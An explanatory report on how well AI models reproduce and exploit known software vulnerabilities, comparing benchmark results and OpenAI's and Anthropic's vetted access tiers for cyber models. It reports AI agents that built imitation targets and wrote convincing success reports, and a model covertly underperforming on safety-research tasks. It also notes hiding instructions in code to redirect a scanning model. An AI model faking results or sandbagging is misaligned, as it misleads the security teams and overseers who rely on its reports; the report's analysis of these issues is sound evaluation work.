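| Cve2PoC, PatchEval | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Description, ready-made test system | 54.3% of 230 CVEs |
| Web study, best combination | Claude Sonnet 4 | Description, source code | 22.5% of 80 CVEs within three tries |
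| FORGE | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 Mini as judge | CVE entry, vulnerable package | 409 of 603 CVEs triggered (68%) |
| ReproBench | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5.2 and two others | CVE number only | 8 of 150 pairs of CVE and model (5.3%) |

These success rates are not comparable because the agents had different amounts of help and the studies checked success differently. In the web study, people confirmed every success by hand. Cve2PoC's programs print a message reporting their own success, which its oracle counts as strong evidence, using a language model only when the output is unclear. The Cve2PoC paper's introduction mentions comparison with a patched version, but the oracle's three layers don't include that comparison. Given what Chen found, 82.9% may well be too high.

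Many of the SecBench.js flaws are also several years old, so the model may have seen exploits for them in its training data. Ullah and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing CVEs published after the training cutoffs of o3 and o4-mini.

Most of these models are now out of date, so the 2025 success rates don't measure what current models can do. When Ullah and colleagues replaced CVE-GENIE's team of agents with a single o3 agent, it reproduced none of 15 CVEs that the full system could handle. A stronger, current model might not need so much structure. ReproBench, the most recent of these tests, is from September 2026, but it didn't include any restricted models.

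Even the older systems were cheap, with CVE-GENIE costing an average of $2.77 per CVE and FORGE $1.50. By comparison, Ullah and colleagues cite a project in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 memory flaws in Linux, or about ten hours per flaw. A system that costs a few dollars per CVE and fails half the time can still save a security team a lot of work, as long as the team can tell which attempts failed.

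### Why building the environment is often the hard part

An advisory lists what administrators should update but rarely explains how to install the old version. That version may need a particular compiler, build settings and libraries, some of which may no longer be available. The project's instructions may also be wrong, as Lunary's were about the location of important configuration files. CVE-GENIE failed every time it tried to build Discourse, a program for running online forums, because the instructions were on an external site that its agents couldn't open.

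The failure counts mostly support the view that building the software is a bigger obstacle than writing the exploit. CVE-GENIE failed on 413 CVEs. According to Shaikh, 110 of these were setup failures, 198 exceeded the time or cost limit, and 52 had other technical errors, which leaves 53 unexplained. The limits were 45 minutes and $5 per CVE. Ullah and colleagues report that about 80% of the 198 overruns exceeded the cost limit, 41% of them during the build and 59% during exploit writing. These figures imply that about 175 attempts failed during the build, including the setup failures, and about 93 during exploit writing.

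FORGE's failures were more concentrated in the build stage. It failed to build a working application for 179 of its 603 flaws, but it triggered all but 15 of the remaining 424, partly because the targets were easy. FORGE also triggered 182 of 287 flaws that CVE-GENIE had failed to reproduce. Building the original project was probably the obstacle for many of those flaws, since FORGE skips that step.

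In the web study, by contrast, triggering a flaw seems to have been harder than setting up the application. Agents set up a working application for between 20% and 38.8% of the flaws, depending on the agent and model. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave the agents a working application and the exact location of the flaw, but the agents triggered only 8.8% to 21.3% of the flaws. With the best combination of agent and model, 70% of the proofs of concept ran without errors, but only 21.3% triggered the flaw. Much of the difficulty came from logging in, which is arguably part of preparing the environment. In a test on 12 flaws that let an attacker alter database queries, the same combination succeeded on 67% when people supplied a login token and on 8% when it had no login information.

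Router software is harder still because it needs a particular processor and settings stored on the device, which the tester usually has to imitate on an ordinary computer. In He and colleagues' test, the real software ran properly in only 11 of the 150 pairings of a CVE with a model, and the agents triggered the flaw in 8 of those 11. Six of the 16 successful runs involved a Xiaomi router with the same type of processor as the test machine, so the agents didn't have to imitate the processor.

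When agents couldn't get the real software running, they often wrote a substitute. In 204 of the 450 runs (45.3%), the agent built a program with the same kind of flaw and attacked that. The reports were often convincing, with real crashes and plausible exploits. For another Xiaomi flaw, the agent assumed in 14 of 15 runs that the router's software was unavailable and built an imitation. In the remaining run, it checked the manufacturer's download server and found the software there. CVE-GENIE's agents also built mock-ups, and some persisted through five rounds of criticism. A company that accepted such a report would wrongly believe it had tested its router.

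This work may be easier for a security team than for these research systems. The printing company already has a working server and can copy it, with its settings, into a test system, which saves much of the rebuilding.

### Where people still intervene

People supply things that an agent can't get, such as login details, licensed software or a physical device. CVE-GENIE works only through typed commands, so it can't reproduce flaws that require clicking through a website, and it can't use a proof of concept published as a video. Liu and colleagues also barred the agents in their web study from using a browser, but suggest that browser control would help.

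People also decide when to try again. One CVE-GENIE run failed because an agent had changed a system setting during installation, and a fresh attempt succeeded. Ullah and colleagues found that the critic agents rejected some valid reproductions, so a team that treated every rejection as final would miss flaws the system had reproduced.

Someone should also read the proof of concept before the team acts on it, to check that it runs the affected version of the real software and reaches the flaw by a route an attacker could use. This may take only a few minutes for a short program. The faulty OpenSSL program that Chen examined even had a code comment containing the words "simulate vulnerability".

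## How well do current models perform in controlled experiments?

Tests newer than CVE-GENIE's have included restricted models. Their results are much stronger, but they depend heavily on how much help the model gets. For the printing company's parser, the easiest kind of test would give the model a description of the caption flaw, and the model would have to produce a photograph that triggers it. In a harder test, the model would get the photograph and have to write an exploit. In the hardest, it would start on an office computer with no hint of any flaw and have to find its own way to the order database.

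### Reproducing known flaws

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in open-source software. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the vulnerable source code, and has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the patched one. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

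These scores, all published by June, leave little room to distinguish strong models on CyberGym. They also don't show that a model could reproduce 85% of the CVEs on a security team's list. CyberGym supplies working test systems, so the agent skips the rebuilding step at which CVE-GENIE and FORGE often failed.

### Turning a crash into an exploit

In *ExploitGym*, the agent starts with an input that triggers a flaw but by default doesn't see the patch. To pass, it has to capture a secret, and a second AI agent has to confirm from the record of the attempt that the exploit used the intended flaw. Of the 898 flaws, 520 are in ordinary programs such as FFmpeg, 185 are in V8 and 193 are in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

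In May 2026, with a limit of two hours per flaw and the standard protections switched off, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws (17.5%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13.4%). GPT-5.4 came next with 54, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 15. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on ordinary programs and V8, but GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws and Mythos Preview only 12. A successful GPT-5.5 attempt cost about $23 on average. With the protections on, success rates fell substantially, but the models still exploited some flaws.

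Scores depend heavily on whether the model must use the intended flaw. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview captured the secret on 226 tasks, but on 69 of them it did so without properly using the flaw it had been given. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, but a team deciding whether a particular CVE needs an urgent patch would learn nothing about that CVE from those 69 tasks, though it would want to know how else the model got in.

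OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber could exploit the vulnerabilities it reproduced. The model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits with the same tools.

ExploitBench is much narrower, with 41 patched flaws, all in V8. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built it. V8's sandbox stays on, and the agent gets both the vulnerable program and the patch. Cheng and colleagues explain that the benchmark divides the route to a full exploit into 16 abilities, grouped in five tiers. The highest tier is running any code in the whole V8 process. Software checks every ability, with no human or AI judge. At the lower tiers, it compares the exploit's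 effect on the vulnerable and patched versions. At the higher tiers, it reruns the exploit with memory arranged differently each time, so an exploit that relies on one fixed address fails.

In the May results, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it with the standard tools, though one did on two flaws with proprietary tools. For CVE-2023-6702, Mythos Preview's exploit worked almost every time, whereas the publicly known exploits depended partly on luck. Lee and the developer of an earlier exploit had once discussed the plan Mythos Preview used, but dismissed it as too complex.

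GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the technology company noze. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. Because the model is recent, its training data may have included descriptions of the older flaws, which could explain some of the drop. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, or some may be impossible to exploit.

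Memorization can't explain all the progress. Cheng and colleagues also tested models on 12 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The real attacks on these contracts became known only after the models' training data ended. Given eight tries at each contract, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation.

GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench but only 42.4% on ExploitGym, even though OpenAI considers ExploitBench harder. ExploitBench leaves more protections on and gives the agent less information about the flaw. The choice of flaws is a likely reason for the gap. ExploitBench takes its flaws from a tracker of V8 exploits, so people had probably exploited most of them already. Many of ExploitGym's flaws come from sources that provide an input to trigger the flaw but no exploit. If some of those flaws can't be exploited, no model could score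 100% on ExploitGym.

### Why ExploitGym scores from different runs don't match

| Run | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| *ExploitGym* paper, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% |
| *ExploitGym* paper, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 13.4% |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 25.95% |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% |
| OpenAI, after its change of implementation | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% |
| OpenAI, after its change of implementation | GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue | 42.4% |
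| OpenAI, after its change of implementation | GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% |

GPT-5.6-Cyber outscored GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model it replaced, at writing exploits when OpenAI ran both on the same setup in August, even though its score in the table is lower. By then, OpenAI had moved ExploitGym to what it called a "new internal implementation". If GPT-5.6-Cyber also scored about 32% in August, GPT-5.5-Cyber must have scored less than that on the new setup, at least seven points below its June result. The change in the test would then account for the entire apparent decline.

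It is hard to tell which part of the change mattered. OpenAI's August announcement describes the new environments as isolated and security-hardened, with strict monitoring for misaligned behaviour, but doesn't mention different tasks, time limits or protections. Better isolation could lower scores on its own, for instance by stopping agents from downloading a published exploit or finding the secret by an unintended route. Monitoring could also lower scores by ending some runs early. But a shorter time limit would have the same effect, so these explanations are only guesses.

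By June, OpenAI had reported 25.95% for GPT-5.5, almost twice the rate in the *ExploitGym* paper. More time, more attempts per flaw or a looser definition of success could each explain the difference. The number of tasks is also unclear, because 25.95% could mean 233 successes out of 898 tasks or 48 out of the 185 V8 flaws.

Comparisons within a single setup, such as GPT-6 Cyber against GPT-5.6-Cyber, are much more reliable than comparisons across setups. GPT-6 Cyber's score of 48.5% therefore doesn't mean that models became almost three times as good as Mythos Preview in six months.

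### Real systems with no planted flaw

In FrontierCyber, the security laboratory Irregular gives a model a current, off-the-shelf product and a verifiable goal, such as running code on a server. Nobody plants a flaw or prepares a route to the goal, so the model may have to discover a new vulnerability or find that a known one works in that configuration.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the result of work with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular sorts the challenges by how hard it expects them to be:

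| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Irregular's predictions of difficulty therefore don't match these models' results very well, and a model may succeed against a system that looks hard to break into. The Elite results suggest a limit, however, and Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

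In one challenge, an app on an up-to-date phone had permission to read text messages but not change them. GPT-6 Astra worked out how the phone's software handled the messages, practised on databases belonging to its own apps, and then altered the target message. In another challenge, it found a new flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine and ran its own code there. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox for that test, so a complete attack on an ordinary user would need a second flaw.

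### Whole networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models on ranges, which are simulated networks of computers and services. The model begins with access to the network and must carry out an entire attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete.

The AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step hacking test, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on Cooling Tower, a range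 that imitates an industrial control system. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in 7 of 10 could have a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Mythos Preview are effectively the same.

The institute has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, is a company network whose security design was reviewed and whose builders left no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its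 last run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

The models had some advantages. The institute switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. If the error also affected GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, its failures suggest that the extra access alone wasn't enough for success.

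Twelve successes in a row are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network. If its true success rate were 75%, a streak like this would happen only about 3% of the time. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they are much weaker evidence of how often the model could break into a different one.

The lack of defenders also matters for red teaming, which partly tests whether staff notice the attack. A model that finds a route through an unmonitored network might still be detected in one that a security team is watching. Irregular scored evasion separately in a set of smaller tasks, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks in the same set.

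### Are specialised models more capable, or mainly more willing?

In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber beat GPT-5.5 on all three benchmarks that OpenAI reported, which were CyberGym, ExploitGym and SEC-bench Pro. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find and prove flaws in complex software, it scored 69.8% against 63.1%. The cyber model's extra training could have raised its scores, but so could its lower refusal rate, because a refusal counts as a failure.

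The August results were more mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than the general GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym and on a test of finding new flaws and judging their severity. But GPT-5.6 Sol won on two others:

- In a test of finding vulnerabilities and reporting them, OpenAI believes GPT-5.6-Cyber lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. For a team that has to persuade a maintainer to act, that is a real weakness.
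- On ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol performed best within the standard limit of 300 turns, a turn being one step in the agent's work. When OpenAI allowed 600 turns, the gap narrowed. GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, so a tight limit probably hurts it more.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote full V8 exploits in ExploitBench, but it completed only 2% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's refusal test, even with Daybreak Blue. In one example that OpenAI published, it refused a request with no context for a program to get past the password store on a Mac and decrypt Chrome's cookies. The model may respond differently when a task comes with a test system and a clear purpose, although the two tests also covered different kinds of work.

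The results for GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6 Astra are also mixed. If OpenAI used all 898 flaws, GPT-6 Cyber's lead on ExploitGym is about 55 exploits, which is probably too many to be due to chance. But on a 288-challenge version of FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 96. That difference could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the specialised model is better at attacking real products.

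A new general model seems to add more capability than specialised training does. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6-Cyber, the previous generation's specialised model, by about ten points on ExploitGym, while specialised training added another six. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute also sees hacking skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy.

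The specialised models seem somewhat more capable than general models at developing exploits from known flaws, but their larger advantage is that they refuse fewer requests. A team whose general model already does the work it needs may gain little from switching, and might even get worse reports. But if a general model keeps refusing a team's requests, the team might be unable to do the work at all without a specialised one.

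### What a failed attempt shows

A failure may mean only that the model ran out of time. ExploitGym's average times imply that Mythos Preview spent about 112 of its 120 minutes on each flaw that it didn't exploit as intended, so it was usually still working near the limit, and more time might have helped. GPT-5.5 spent about 73 minutes on each failure, which suggests that it often stopped early. Claude Opus 4.7 spent only 14 minutes. It probably gave up or declined in many cases, even though the researchers had arranged for safeguards to be off, so more time probably wouldn't have helped it.

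Chance also affects the results. A model with a 30% chance of completing a network attack on each attempt will fail five attempts in a row about one time in six.

In the earlier triage example, 10% of the findings were exploitable. If a model exploited 48.5% of those, matching GPT-6 Cyber's ExploitGym score, a failed attempt would lower the probability that a finding is exploitable only from 10% to about 5.4%. The real figure depends on the flaws and the protections.

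Negative results also go out of date as models improve. A company that tested a network like Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer might have seen every attack fail and concluded that its defences were sound. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra could break into such a network every time. A team should therefore record the model, time limit and number of attempts with each failure, and repeat important tests when a stronger model becomes available.

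A model may also do poor work without disclosing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research. OpenAI linked the difference to the model's ethical doubts.

OpenAI's finding concerned research on AI safety, so it isn't evidence that GPT-6 Astra holds back when it tests software for flaws. But writing an exploit could plausibly raise similar doubts, and a failure caused by holding back would look the same as one caused by a lack of ability. A security team can check for this by including a flaw it already knows is exploitable. If the model fails on that one too, the team can't conclude much from its other failures.

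## Who gets which model, and what does each level of access allow?

OpenAI and Anthropic each have four main levels of access. Anyone can use the general level, and the companies vet applicants for the other three. As a rule, writing secure code needs no approval, defensive investigation needs some, and penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) needs the most. The table follows OpenAI's help page from late November 2026 and Anthropic's guide for applicants from 2 December.

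| Level | Who can use it | Permitted work | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI general access | Any customer | Secure code review, patching, general defence | Standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Vulnerability triage, malware analysis, detection rules, incident response, checking patches | Identity check; hardware key for individuals |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Stronger verification and access controls |
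| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a second approval | Same as Red | Approved network addresses |
| Anthropic general access | Any customer | Code review, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | Classifiers block most other security work |
| Defense Access | Approved individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, detection rules, vulnerability triage and validation | Identity check, multi-factor sign-in, data retention |
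| Red Team Access | Approved organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Proof of offensive work, company devices, background checks |
| Specialized Access | Approved organisations, up to 25 users | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and similar | Review with the US government |
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Scanning their own code | Findings and patches only |

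Exploitability testing is close to the line between access levels. Anthropic allows "vulnerability triage and validation" under Defense Access but reserves exploit development for Red Team Access. OpenAI lists patch validation under Blue and exploit validation under Red. The printing company's tester could therefore expect the lower level to help with a photograph that crashes the parser, but might need the higher level to find out whether 4,000 well-chosen bytes can take over the server.

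A printing company probably couldn't get Red Team Access, the higher level. Anthropic intends it for penetration testing firms and for in-house red teams whose core work is offensive. If a company relies on outside testers, Anthropic wants the testing firm to apply.

### From opposite policies to similar ones

In April the two companies differed much more in how widely they gave access. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that OpenAI was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of verified defenders, while Anthropic had just restricted Mythos Preview to 11 organisations. That count leaves out about 40 others that also had access. *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) puts Project Glasswing's initial membership at about 50.

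OpenAI defended broad access to GPT-5.6 in its safety report, saying that the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so releasing it widely would give defenders time to strengthen their systems. It aimed its safeguards at large-scale malicious use. The argument for broad access is weaker for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates at its top level of cyber capability. Anthropic defended restricted access when it expanded Glasswing in June, saying that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of a model with Mythos-level hacking ability.

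Since then, Anthropic has widened access, while OpenAI has narrowed its highest tier of access. Independent bug hunters can now apply to use Mythos under Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to reply in two days. OpenAI gave its updated GPT-5.5-Cyber to only about 30 partners in June, according to CyberMaterial. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse.

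### What Daybreak approval changes

Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on OpenAI's strongest models. On GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue users get the same safeguards as everyone else. They have to choose between a stronger model that may block the work and a weaker one that is more likely to do it.

The models can differ greatly in strength. GPT-6 Astra solved more than twice as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reports an ExploitGym score for "GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue", a combination that Blue customers can't currently use. OpenAI says it is working on giving these customers reduced refusals on Astra. Its rating of Astra as "Critical" is a likely reason for the delay.

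In August, OpenAI described Blue as removing the system-level safeguards. The November help page instead describes "reduced refusals" and says most existing safeguards still apply. OpenAI's troubleshooting guide warns that the system may still block or slow an approved user's request, or send it to another model. "Classifiers removed" is therefore a fair summary of OpenAI's August announcement, but Blue users may still encounter some classifiers.

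Every Daybreak Red organisation can use GPT-5.6-Cyber and gets fewer refusals from the general models, including Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval, but organisations without it may not lose much, since Astra performed nearly as well on ExploitGym. GPT-5.5-Cyber is available only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from its API on 1 February 2027.

OpenAI's August announcement offered Red to approved individuals too. By November, only businesses could apply, though a few individuals had access as exceptions.

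After approval, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also turn it on before making a request. Otherwise, the request goes through with standard safeguards, and a team that forgot this step could easily conclude that the model refuses its work.

General access also varies by user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of dual-use work for users flagged as potentially high risk.

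### Two requests about one published flaw

OpenAI's React comparison from May 2026 shows how much the level can matter. The flaw, CVE-2025-55182, lets an attacker run code on a website's server. OpenAI compared three levels of access using two different requests, and showed only two levels for each:

| Request | GPT-5.5, general access | GPT-5.5, approved user | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and document a proof of concept | Blocked, or declined with safer alternatives | Wrote an exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on | Not shown |
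| Run the exploit on a live domain | Not shown | Declined, offered to check the owner's systems for affected versions | Wrote the attack tool and tested it on the local server |

The first request is for the kind of reproduction that a security team does after every serious advisory. A team with general access would get no exploit to test its patch against.

The second request carries more risk because it names a live target. The domain was a placeholder, and GPT-5.5-Cyber reported success only against the local server, but the tool it wrote could attack the named domain.

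When OpenAI published the comparison, it said its safeguards would still stop approved users of GPT-5.5 from stealing credentials, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems. The examples are single responses chosen by the company, so they illustrate the policy but don't show how reliably the models follow it.

### What a 95% completion rate measures

In OpenAI's August test of advanced requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with general access and 2.0% with Blue, compared with 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI asked for a Mac program that decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites, only GPT-5.6-Cyber began to answer. Intruders could use such a program to steal data from an employee's laptop, and red teams could use it to demonstrate that risk.

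Blue made almost no difference here, although approval had made a large difference to the React request in May. The most likely reason is that the requests involved different kinds of work. The React request cited a public advisory and didn't name a live target, while the August requests were closer to what an attacker would ask for. The two examples also used different models, which could explain some of the contrast.

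The 95% figure is the share of requests that GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, whether or not the answers were correct. If half of GPT-5.5-Cyber's answers contained working code and only 30% of GPT-5.6-Cyber's did, both models would produce about 29 working answers per 100 requests, despite completion rates of 57% and 95%. GPT-5.6-Cyber probably did produce more working answers, because it also beat its predecessor on ExploitGym, which checks whether exploits work. It scored only 32.1% there, but the tasks differ, so that score can't be combined with the completion rate to give a success rate.

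Penligent, a security vendor, also warns that a model answering a request doesn't prove that a flaw can cause harm under realistic protections. A model that answers more requests also produces more code for the team to check.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates. This gave OpenAI a practical reason to measure responses.

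### Anthropic's tiers

Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so Anthropic's access levels differ mainly in their safeguards. Legitimate security work is hard to tell from attacks, so with Fable 5 Anthropic blocked most work that could be either. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its current general-access models still block most cyber work. Customers can use them to look for flaws in their own source code, but malware analysis or exploit validation may trigger the classifiers.

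Until October, Anthropic ran two schemes for vetted users. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations responsible for critical software, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. It was meant to give them time to fix flaws before models of similar ability reached the public or attackers. The other scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, eased safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models for a wider group but didn't include Mythos. Google offered a head start similar to Glasswing's in September, when it gave vetted defenders first use of Gemini 4 Argon.

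In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026), Anthropic promised to add Mythos to the verification programme within weeks. It did so on 6 October, when it also introduced the three tiers. Anthropic now adjusts the safeguards to the tier, so a bug hunter with Defense Access and a bank's red team with Red Team Access can both use Mythos 5.2 and get different answers to the same request.

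Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access, the highest tier, and don't need a new approval for current models. New applicants for that tier must show that they are authorised to test critical systems, and must describe what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Operating critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, isn't enough to qualify. Anthropic expects most operators to need only Defense Access, since most of their security work is defensive.

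Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic considers more than an applicant's competence and honesty. According to its October guide, it may reject organisations whose main business isn't defence against cyberattacks, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also weighs the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel an organisation to share its access, so two equally skilled red teams in different countries could get different decisions.

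### Findings and patches without the model

Most companies don't have a red team and may not want to run a restricted model, but they can still get some of the benefit through a product or service that uses one for them. The clearest example is Claude Security, which has run on Mythos 5 since August. A Claude Enterprise customer selects source code for Mythos to scan but can't send requests to the model directly. For each suspected flaw, the customer receives a category, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix.

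Anthropic reasons that direct access creates most of the danger. Someone who can talk to a model can rephrase a request after a refusal, break an attack into harmless-looking pieces, or ask for an exploit once the model has found a flaw. A product that accepts only source code and returns only findings and patches removes most of those opportunities. Anthropic also says that it and its partners check that the model stays within the product's purpose.

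This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. An attacker can learn where to look from a description of a flaw or from a patch. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, but nearly all commercial software includes open-source parts that other companies use too. A scan of the printing company's website could reveal a flaw in a parser that thousands of other sites depend on. The customer also controls the code that Mythos reads, and could hide instructions in it to try to redirect the model.

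The larger drawback for exploitability testing is that the customer gets no exploit. Claude Security might find that the parser never checks the caption length and suggest the one-line fix, but the printing company would have nothing to test against a copy of its server. When the customer works on a patch interactively, Claude uses whichever models the customer already has. A person must approve every patch.

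Security firms can also use a restricted model on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. They agree the limits of each job with the customer and review the findings before anyone acts on them. OpenAI doesn't let them give the customer access to the model. The work can include red teaming and penetration testing, which go well beyond a code scan. This is probably the most realistic way for the printing company to have a restricted model attack its server.

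Anthropic distinguishes these arrangements by how much the customer controls:

- In a managed service, the security firm's staff use Claude and review the finished work before the customer sees it.
- In a constrained product, the customer uses a tool built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic began accepting applications for these after October, and only for defensive work.
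- In an unconstrained product, the customer could give the model instructions. Anthropic doesn't yet allow these.

A firm needs a separate approval for each service or product, even if Anthropic has already approved it to use Claude on its own systems.

Some defenders can get help without paying full price. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to request subsidised access. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched its OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular scans, and a programme that sends engineers and models to defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

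### Identity, security and records

An attacker could get access to a restricted model by lying on an application or by taking over an honest user's account. Most of the access conditions make one of these harder.

Both companies check identity first. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a physical government document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation supplies its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI requires individuals to be at least 18 and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. After discovering a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told those users to apply again.

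At the Red Team level, Anthropic asks for evidence of what applicants do, as well as who they are. A testing firm can show a recognised accreditation, full membership in FIRST, or a recent CVE credit (a catalogue entry naming the firm as the finder of a flaw). A smaller firm without any of these must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and provide a client reference or an edited work document. In-house teams must also supply evidence of their company's wider security programme. Anthropic prefers documents it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

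Individual Daybreak users must sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device containing a secret that never leaves it. When the user signs in, the key uses the secret to answer a challenge from the real website, so a fake login page can't collect a password and reuse it. OpenAI doesn't accept a passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager as a substitute. It first announced 1 September as the date for this rule, but according to its help pages, existing users have until 1 October. Anyone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

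Programs that use a model usually identify themselves with an API key, which works like a long password. Developers sometimes leave these keys in code that other people can read, and a thief can then use them from anywhere. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers' keys to expire within seven days, and from 15 December it won't allow API keys at all. It will also require a phishing-resistant second step at sign-in, as it already does for the higher tiers.

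OpenAI also requires organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through its API to send requests from an approved internet address, so a stolen key alone won't work from an attacker's own computer. Anthropic's Red Team customers must control outgoing network traffic, use devices they manage, and run background checks on staff.

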